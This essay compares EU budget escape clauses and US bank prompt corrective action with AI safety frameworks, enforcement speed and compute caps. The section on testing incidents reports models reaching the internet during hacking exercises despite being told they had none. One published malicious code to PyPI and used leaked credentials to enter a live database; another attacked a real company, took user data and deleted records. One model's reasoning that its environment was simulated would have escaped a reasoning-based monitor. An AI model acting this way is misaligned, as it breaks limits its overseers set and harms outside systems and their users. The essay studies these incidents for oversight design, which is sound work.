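A government that expects to exceed its spending path can ask the other governments for permission under one of the Pact's two escape clauses before anyone considers a penalty. The general escape clause covers all member states at once during a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, and the national escape clause covers a single state. AI developers have written similar exceptions into their safety frameworks in case a rival moves ahead with weaker safeguards.

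### The general escape clause, 2020 to 2023

The EU created the general clause in 2011 and first used it in March 2020, when governments were closing shops and factories to slow Covid-19. The Commission proposed activating it on 20 March, and the finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments still had to submit their plans, but nobody expected them to keep to the normal limits. The EU's combined deficit reached almost 7% of GDP that year.

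The general escape clause stayed in force until the end of 2023, although EU output was back at its pre-pandemic level by about the end of 2021. The Commission had planned to end it after 2022, but then Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices jumped. Under the 2024 rules, the Council activates the clause for one year at a time and can renew it while the downturn lasts.

### The national clause and the defence allowance

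Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) sets out how a single state can get an exception. The state makes a request, the Commission analyses it and issues a recommendation, and the Council then has four weeks to decide. The Council can grant the exception only if exceptional circumstances outside the state's control are having a major impact on its public finances, and if the extra spending would not endanger their sustainability over the medium term. The Council must set an end date, but it can extend the exception more than once, by up to a year each time, if the circumstances persist.

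In March 2025 the European Commission proposed that states apply together for permission to spend more on defence. It argued that Russia's war and its threat to European security met the test. A state with permission may exceed its path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. If it borrowed the full amount in all four years, its debt would rise by about 6% of GDP.

Austria received permission to use the escape clause in February 2026, joining sixteen other states (Agence Europe, *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact*, 2026). The permission also covered 2025, which had already ended, so outside approval doesn't always come before the spending. Spain received permission later in the year (The Brussels Times, *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats*). By November, nineteen of the 27 member states were using the clause (Federalna).

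The EU has since extended the allowance to energy security. Guidance published in August 2026 covers nuclear power, electricity grids, hydrogen and renewables, among other things, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026). Energy spending has to fit within the same 1.5% ceiling. Eunews reports that it is also limited to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, so a state could use up the full amount in two years. These limits match the control account's thresholds for a Commission report, so a state can now overspend on energy by about as much as would otherwise bring it to the edge of one.

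### What the allowance would change for Italy

The allowance loosens the limit on spending growth, but a deficit procedure still closes only when the deficit is below 3% of GDP. Italy could leave the procedure in spring 2027, but its forecast deficit of 2.9% for 2026 leaves a margin of only 0.1% of GDP, or a little over €2 billion.

Suppose Italy borrowed an extra 0.5% of GDP for defence in 2026, on top of what the forecast assumes. Without the allowance, the Council could count this as a departure from Italy's corrective path, which might eventually lead to a fine. The allowance would protect Italy from the fine, but its deficit would still be about 3.4% of GDP, and the procedure would probably stay open until at least 2028. If Italy used the full 1.5%, the deficit would be 4.4%. This helps explain why the government declined the allowance in 2025.

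The allowance is therefore least useful to a state with a deficit close to 3%. A state with a deficit of 1% can use all of it and stay out of the procedure, while one with a deficit of 6% will be in the procedure for years anyway.

### Whether exceptions save a rule or empty it

The argument for escape clauses is that governments will break a rule they can't follow in a crisis, and may not return to it afterwards. In 2003 the ministers had no lawful exception that fitted Germany and France, so they invented one, and the Court annulled it. In 2020 nearly every state exceeded the 3% limit, but the general escape clause made this lawful. The EU did return to the rule after the clause ended, although it had rewritten much of it in the meantime. In July 2024 the Council opened seven new deficit procedures, including those against France and Italy.

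The argument against escape clauses is that the exception gradually becomes normal. For Austria, one clause or the other applies in every year from 2020 to 2028 except 2024. The Council endorsed most of the first national plans in January 2025. Two months later, the Commission proposed letting states exceed them because of the war in Ukraine, which had already lasted almost three years when the plans were endorsed. States did have some new reason for alarm, because the United States had begun to cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe. But higher defence spending is unlikely to be temporary. Federalna reports that the Commission expects it to rise from 1.9% of GDP in 2026 to 2.2% in 2028, the last year of the allowance. In 2029, governments will have to cut other spending, raise taxes or ask for an extension.

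So far the exceptions seem to have loosened the rule without making it ineffective. The allowance is capped, and Bulgaria faces a fine even after the Commission deducted its defence spending. If the Council extends the allowance year after year from 2029, the second argument will look much stronger.

### Exclusions and delays in the AI Act

The AI Act has a much broader exception for defence, because it does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Nobody has to request this exclusion, and it has no end date. The word "exclusively" narrows it somewhat, because a company that sells the same system to an army and to the public still has duties for the public version. The fiscal rules have no such exclusion. Defence spending counts towards the deficit, and a government needs the Council's permission to exceed its path to pay for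 it.

The EU has also postponed parts of the Act. As 高 reports, an amending law called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose model providers' duties did not change.

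Like the general escape clause, this delay applies to everyone and has an end date. But it would have been hard to justify under the fiscal rules' test, which requires circumstances outside the authorities' control, because the authorities were late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance.

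### What developers may do if a rival moves ahead

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when the company placed its model Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity.

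Anthropic dropped a firmer commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones.

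Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. It makes any duty to delay depend on rivals.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as its lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
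| A close rival that can't make that argument | No commitment to delay |

In the first situation, the duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the last row, which describes a real race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The commitments cover models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so they may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, though it did not consider its newest released model to have met it.

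Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes rivals into account in its ordinary risk assessment. Under version 3.1, the latest that Google DeepMind lists, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches that of similar models. Google doesn't have to declare an exception in either case, so outsiders may never learn that a rival's weak safeguards changed a decision. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

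### Why a rival's carelessness is a tempting excuse

Google is right that a second unprotected model adds little risk if criminals can already get help from a first, but every developer can reason this way. Suppose three companies have released equally capable models without a filter against weapons requests. If one restores its filter, criminals will use the other two, so the company may lose customers without making anyone much safer. The risk falls substantially only when all three restore their filters, and none has a good reason to go first.

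Deficits are simpler, because a country that borrows €1 billion adds €1 billion to the euro area's debt whatever its neighbours do. A finance minister therefore can't point to France's overspending to claim that their own is harmless. This makes an exception based on what others are doing more dangerous for AI than it would be for budgets. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps, because two companies that both kept it could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But they could still lower them almost to the level of the least careful developer.

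### Which fiscal conditions could apply to developers

| | National escape clause | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Council, on the Commission's recommendation | OpenAI | Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer, in some cases with the board and a trust |
| End date | Required | None | None |
| Size limit | 1.5% of GDP a year for defence and energy together | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | None fixed in advance |
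| Publication | Public recommendation and decision | Public acknowledgement | Risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must approve a risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This check is useful, but it is internal to the company. SB 53 adds little, because a developer that uses an exception in its own framework is still following the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate documents for legal compliance, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so violating their better-known policies might not break the law.

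Outside approval would be the most valuable addition, partly because companies know too little about each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Suppose it has five close rivals, all careful, and an independent 90% chance of finding strong evidence that each one is careful. It would find such evidence for all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). In the other 41% of cases, its commitment to match them would lapse even though all five were careful.

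The AI Office receives model reports from every company that signed the Code of Practice, so it could compare safeguards better than any of the companies could. It could also act against the careless rival, which might make the exception unnecessary, whereas the Council can't do anything similar about Russia. But the AI Office can act only against rivals it has authority over, and a government may want its own companies to win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for laws with speed limits but insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that shared this fear would probably approve most requests for an exception whenever a Chinese developer came close.

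The regulator can easily require an end date, but the rival's model will still be there when the permission expires, so each renewal will seem as justified as the first. The regulator could at least make every renewal depend on progress with the missing safeguard. It could also supervise the developer more closely for as long as the developer used the exception, as would happen to Italy.

The size limit would need more adaptation. The fiscal ceiling is measured from a state's own path, whereas OpenAI's limit is measured from the rival's safeguards and falls if they weaken. Since safeguards have no common unit, a regulator would have to list in advance which ones a company may relax, for which users, and which must always stay in place. If the list were left until a race had begun, companies would press for fewer mandatory safeguards.

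Publication would probably be the easiest requirement to keep during a race because it takes a company little time. An announcement could show attackers where safeguards had become weaker, but the regulator could publish the reasons and withhold the technical details.

AI companies sometimes hold back despite competition. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. However, each company chose the length of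 its own pause and can end it at any time.

Longer pauses would be harder to sustain. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, so if open-weight developers kept up their pace, a four-month pause by the leaders would erase their lead. Anthropic's firmest commitment to delay would then lapse, even if its safeguards still weren't ready.

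## Slow procedures and harm that cannot be undone

A four-month lead is about as long as the Council normally takes just to decide whether a deficit is excessive. This pace works under the Pact because a government that overspends for a few more months does limited and mostly repairable damage. Some breaches by AI developers are similar, but others could do permanent harm within days.

### From overspending to a fine

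Suppose a euro government starts to overspend in January 2025, ends the year with a deficit well above 3% of GDP, and ignores everything the Council sends it. The table uses the usual reporting dates and the longest normal time limits.

| Step | Date | Months since the overspending began |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat publishes the 2025 deficit | April 2026 | 16 |
| Council finds an excessive deficit | July 2026 | 18 |
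| Deadline for effective action | January 2027 | 24 |
| Council finds that there was no effective action | February 2027 | 25 |
| First fine | March 2027 | 26 |
| Formal notice | April 2027 | 27 |
| Fine for ignoring the notice | August 2027 | 31 |

More than two thirds of the wait for the first fine passes before the Council makes its first decision, although the Commission's forecasts usually give some warning. Bulgaria's case is moving slightly faster. EUalive considers a fine possible in early 2027, about two years after the start of the year that led to the case. Other cases have taken much longer. The Council set Spain's targets in 2013 and did not find that Spain had missed them until July 2016.

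### How quickly a frontier model changes

A developer can train a model in less time than the Council takes to complete some of these steps. With 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of its theoretical speed), a developer would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under three days and California's 10^26 in about four weeks. Preparing the data and refining the model afterwards take longer. But if the two-week notification period started only when this run crossed the EU's threshold, the developer could be well past that threshold before it notified the AI Office.

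Companies also use and test models before they sell them. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. By September its newer models included Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a regulator had found a fault in the January version and given Anthropic the Pact's six months to correct it, the deadline would have fallen in July. By then Anthropic was using Mythos 5, and on 30 July it reported that this model had broken into real systems.

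### What gradual enforcement assumes

Giving an offender two years makes sense if the harm grows slowly, somebody can see it early, and the offender can undo it later. A deficit usually meets all three conditions. A government that runs a deficit of 5% of GDP instead of 3% for two years adds an extra 4% of GDP to its debt. At an interest rate of 4%, this costs it 0.16% of GDP a year. It can reverse the increase by keeping its budget balance half a point of GDP better for eight years. Budgets and forecasts are public, so other governments can usually see the trouble coming, though Greece showed that they may not see how bad it is.

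Harm from AI can arrive all at once. Suppose a model without adequate safeguards has a 1% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe. This figure is invented and surely far too high for most models. The chance of at least one catastrophe over n months is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 6% over the six months allowed for effective action and 23% over the 26 months before a first fine. A government that finally balances its budget can start to pay off its debt, but a developer that fixes the problem in month 27 can't reduce any harm that has already happened.

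Dangerous abilities are also harder to detect early, because testers can establish only a minimum for what a model can do. Anthropic didn't find the break-in by the January version of Opus 4.6 until August.

Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, though it can't take back help the model has already given to a criminal. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. Neither the developer nor a regulator can then recall the model, so a fine can punish the developer without limiting the damage.

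### Anthropic's testing incidents

All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened before any regulator would normally have stepped in. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its first report, Anthropic identified Irregular as the company that ran the test environment.

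Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action. By its 69th, it had decided to publish malicious code on PyPI, the site from which programmers install most Python software. It then took over a thousand actions to get an account, during which it looked for a phone number and briefly tried to find money to pay for one. When it finally published the code, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another one when the session timed out.

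In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

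The damage was fairly small, and the circumstances were unusual. Anthropic had told the models to hack something and had removed their normal cyber safeguards, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is close, but much better evidence that models can cause harm within a day or two and before they are released. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. One of the four models was an unfinished version and another was a research model for internal use, so a rule that applied only from release would have covered neither.

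Anthropic also found in tests that its new live monitors, which block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

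Public officials cannot step in during a run that is over in a day, but a regulator can require developers to isolate their test environments, monitor runs live and give someone on duty the authority to stop them.

### Three replies to the objection

Debt crises can be sudden too. Greece asked for emergency loans in April 2010, six months after the first revision of its deficit. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and five days later the Bank of England had to start buying government bonds to halt a collapse in their price. A country also cannot undo all the harm that follows a debt crisis. Many young Greeks emigrated and never returned.

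The point about deficits is fair, but it is a poor defence of slow enforcement, because deadlines and small fines are useless at that speed. European governments answered the Greek crisis with loans and later set up a permanent fund for such cases. A loan can give a government time to repair its budget, but no comparable rescue exists once a model's weights are public.

A stronger reply is that most AI breaches so far have been procedural. A developer can still publish a model card three weeks late, and can usually run a skipped test afterwards, so stopping a model over either breach would be excessive. But a procedural breach can become serious because of what the developer does next. A skipped biological test matters much more if the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

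The remaining reply is that regulators can start the clock earlier, during training. Suppose the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every three and a half months, as METR's estimates imply. If a regulator considers a certain length dangerous and needs T months to act, it would have to set its warning level lower by a factor of

2^(T/3.5)

For a six-month delay, the factor is about 3.3, so the regulator would have to issue the warning when models could handle tasks about a third as long, which seems feasible. For the 26 months before a first deficit fine, the factor is about 170, and the regulator would be warning about models that nobody considers dangerous. Early triggers can therefore make up for a procedure that takes months but not one that takes years. They also depend on abilities growing at a steady rate, which nobody can guarantee.

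### A faster ladder for banks

American bank supervisors have used a quicker system since the early 1990s. In the 1980s they sometimes let insolvent banks stay open, hoping the banks would recover, and many people blamed this for increasing the eventual losses. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of rules that requires supervisors to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls.

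Capital is roughly what would remain for a bank's owners if it sold everything at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, and the risk-based ratio gives safer assets less weight. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the bank deposit insurer's manual, sets out five capital categories for banks. The table leaves out two other ratios.

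| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Limits on some ways of attracting deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, limited growth, recovery plan normally due within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay; the supervisor can order a sale of shares or dismiss managers |
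| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used; tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

A bank drops to a lower category as soon as any one of its capital ratios falls into that category. Suppose a bank has assets of $1 billion and capital of $50 million, all of which counts as tangible equity, so its leverage ratio is 5%. A loss of $11 million takes the ratio to 3.9%, and the bank has to stop paying dividends. A total loss of $21 million takes it just below the 3% threshold, and at $31 million it is under 2% and the bank faces closure. The full range of categories spans losses of about 3% of the bank's assets.

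Supervisors can delay closure if they document why another course is better and the FDIC agrees, but this permission lapses after 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, supervisors must close it. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, following its plan, profitable or becoming so, and reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervisory agency and the FDIC must also certify that they expect the bank to survive.

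Under the Pact, a case against a government usually stalls if ministers can't agree on the next finding. The default is reversed for a failing bank, which closes unless officials keep giving written reasons to keep it open.

### How the bank rules performed

The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test, and the results were disappointing. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditors, followed 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and back in reasonable health.

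All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median was 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first going through prompt corrective action. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

*A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) compares this crisis with the one before the reform. About 7.6% of small commercial banks failed between 1986 and 1992, and 5.7% between 2007 and 2013, even though the later recession was worse. The new rules and higher capital probably helped banks survive, and government rescues may have too. But the average loss on a failed bank rose from 21.0% to 26.3%.

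They attribute this to accounts that made failing banks look healthier than they were. In a crisis, a failed bank's assets were typically worth only 75% to 85% of their value in the accounts. A bank with assets of $100 on paper and capital of $2 owes $98. If the assets are worth $80, the bank is $18 short on the day supervisors close it, even though the supervisors followed the rule exactly.

The triggers were late even compared with ordinary supervision. According to *History of the Eighties*, supervisors in the 1980s had mostly restricted troubled banks before the later rules would have required it. More than 80% of the banks that failed in the later crisis had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Supervisors knew about the problems but often took no enforcement action until just before the banks failed.

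### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching the first rung. Its parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, on a measure where 6.5% was enough to count as well capitalised. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. But a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can leave most such losses out of its capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* notes that this was one reason the bank's capital didn't look unusually low.

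Over 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Requests for another $100 billion followed the next day, and the bank closed. Even the 45-day deadline for a recovery plan would have been far too long for a run of this speed.

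Supervisors had foreseen much of this. They had raised concerns about the bank's access to cash and its risk management since 2018, and in June 2022 an internal Federal Reserve report listed its parent among the banks with the largest hidden losses relative to capital. Yet supervisors did not issue the first downgrade until August 2022. By March 2023 the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before receiving it. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed a culture of seeking consensus and gathering ever more evidence.

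GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) therefore urged Congress to add triggers other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management. GAO reports that FDIC officials saw some merit in this but warned that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next. Federal Reserve officials worried that precise criteria would limit examiners' judgement. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures.

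AI regulators face the same difficulty in choosing indicators. Incidents and published test results arrive late, as capital figures did, and a safeguard that looks sound in a safety framework may be much less effective under attack. The age of an unresolved problem is a more promising trigger, because it is easy to measure. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider escalation when a concern stays open for more than one examination cycle. An AI regulator could use a much shorter period and make escalation mandatory.

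### Which breaches need an immediate stop

A regulator should mainly consider whether harm could become permanent before the developer's deadline expires. The seriousness of the breach also matters, but if the developer can repair a serious breach next month, the regulator still has time to give a warning.

| Breach | Can the developer undo the harm? | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | Usually | Deadline, then rising fines |
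| Skipped test on a model that runs only on the company's servers | Mostly | A few days to run the test, with the untested function restricted |
| The same skipped test before publication of the weights | No | No publication until the developer has run the test |
| Missing safeguard against help with weapons | Not after someone has received the help | Switch off the function, then set a deadline for repair |
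| A model acting on outside systems | Partly | Stop the run and any similar tests |
| Poor protection of the weights against theft | Not after a theft | Limit access now, then set a deadline for better security |

Most of the immediate measures are narrow. A company that stops one run or delays one publication can carry on with the rest of its business, but a bank that supervisors have closed rarely reopens. Stopping an AI model should therefore require less certainty than closing a bank.

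The bank rules also let the regulator act before hearing objections. The FDIC normally gives a bank at least 14 days to respond to a proposed order, but if necessary it can issue one that takes effect immediately. The bank then has 14 days to appeal, and the FDIC has 60 days to consider the appeal. The order normally stays in force during that time. Sixty days would be a long time for an AI developer to remain under a mistaken order, so the review should be quicker.

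### What false alarms would cost

False alarms would be common if dangerous models were rare. Suppose developers want to release 100 models in a year and two of them are dangerous. A test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about five in six alarms are false.

The cost of false stops depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If a month's delay costs €200 million, as in the earlier example of a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a two-week stop costs roughly €100 million. The regulator imposes about 5.4 false stops for each dangerous model it catches, so false stops cost about €540 million per dangerous model caught. That is worth paying if a dangerous release would do more harm than this on average. For comparison, SB 53's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage. If each stop lasted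 three months, the €540 million would rise to about €3.3 billion, and the case for imposing the stops would be much weaker.

Delaying a safe model would also hurt its users. A hospital might have to do without a useful tool, and a security team might miss flaws that the model would have found. Officials who had stopped several safe models might hesitate to act on the next alarm, much as the Commission hesitated to propose large fines.

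A regulator can limit these costs by keeping the first stop brief and letting it lapse unless an official gives reasons for renewing it. Under the bank rule, by contrast, the permission to stay open expires. The bank rule's default seems better for publishing weights. If the regulator hasn't finished its review when the period ends, the weights should stay private, because the company can still publish them later but can't withdraw them once it has.

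## A two-stage regime for AI developers, worked through

A rule that keeps weights private applies only after a developer has trained the model. Two proposals from 2025 would apply earlier, by forbidding the largest training runs. They are the closest AI policy has come to a true limit and so a useful starting point for sketching a regime modelled on the Pact.

### A draft treaty with two bands of compute

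*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Companies could keep using older models but could train them further with at most 10^23 FLOP.

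The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Before a monitored run, a new international technical body would receive the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if they looked dangerous. To prevent secret runs, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If inspectors could not tell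 what a registered cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The treaty's deadlines are much shorter than the Pact's. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the treaty's executive council approved an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb the facility.

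But the council decides by consensus, and the draft does not take away the accused state's vote. At first the only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and the right to act alone, so the treaty is weakest in the middle of the escalation, where the Pact has most of its steps.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the two countries first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The Pact's two arms follow roughly the same order, with routine reporting before enforcement.

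### Chips that stop by themselves

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would make an oversized training run technically difficult as well as illegal. One is offline licensing. Each licence allows a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops until an authority issues a new licence. An H100 would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about four weeks.

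Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker is paid. The Pact has nothing similar, since no EU official can block a government's payments when its spending reaches the limit. For monitoring, the proposal relies on a global register of chip production, records of who owns each chip, and identity checks on large cloud customers. Auditors would compare these with the chips' own logs. A company that broke the rules could be fined and lose its licences and its access to new chips.

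The technology isn't ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that licensing through firmware, the software built into a chip, could be available within a year, but a well-funded developer might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware needs several more years of research.

### Why a cap may not hold

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four set a compute threshold for a ban, and the thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold disagreement is understandable because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but it would make negotiations difficult.

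Any figure would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and 16 chips could then reach it in a week. They therefore want to ban research that makes training much more efficient, although they call such bans "normally a bad idea". *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports their reasoning, though not necessarily a ban. It looks at how many past innovations researchers could have discovered under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

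*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Another concern is that developers could get around a cap by spreading a run over many small sites, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that they would be very unlikely to keep such a run secret.

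### An illustrative regime

A limit could also be added to existing law. In 2024, Juijn's *Advanced AI* suggested that the EU add a third tier to the AI Act for models with severe systemic risk, with rules to keep dangerous abilities from forming during training. The regime below is an illustration of such a tier, enforced through a procedure adapted from the Pact. Nobody has proposed this regime, and its numbers mainly serve to keep the arithmetic simple.

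A developer that intends to start a training run above 10^26 FLOP must submit a training plan a month in advance. The plan states the total compute, the capability checks during the run, and the safeguards that each capability level requires. The regulator must endorse the plan before training starts, and no run may exceed 10^27 FLOP.

During the run, the developer reports its compute every week, and the regulator compares the reports with the data centre's logs. Inspectors also visit data centres at random, following Christoph, who suggests random audits and escalating penalties for a permit market. A developer that exceeds its declared total by up to 10% has to explain why, and a larger overshoot opens a case.

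A panel of independent experts decides each case. To make inaction harder, a recommendation from the regulator's staff takes effect after 48 hours unless the panel rejects it and publishes its reasons.

### Larkfield's case

Larkfield, an imaginary developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, has about 290,000 H100 chips. Together they perform 10^25 useful operations a day, so the declared run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP should take 60 days.

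| Date in 2028 | What happens | Compute used (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Larkfield submits its training plan | 0 |
| 1 March | Training starts, with the regulator's approval | 0 |
| 2 May | The ninth weekly report is 5% over the declared total, and the regulator asks why | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| 9 May | The tenth report is 17% over; the regulator opens a case and pauses training for an extra check | 7.0 × 10^26 |
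| 12 May | The model fails the capability check | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 15 May | The panel confirms both breaches and sets a deadline of 29 May | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 29 May | Larkfield misses the deadline | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 30 May | The regulator orders a halt, and daily fines begin | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 24 June | The missing safeguard passes its test, and the halt ends | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 30 September | The regulator closes the case | 7.7 × 10^26 |

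Larkfield kept training past the planned 60 days because the model was still improving. The run reached the 10% tolerance on 5 May, but the regulator did not find out until 9 May. Ten per cent of the plan is six days of training, so weekly reports are too slow to enforce the tolerance. The regulator would need daily figures towards the end of a run.

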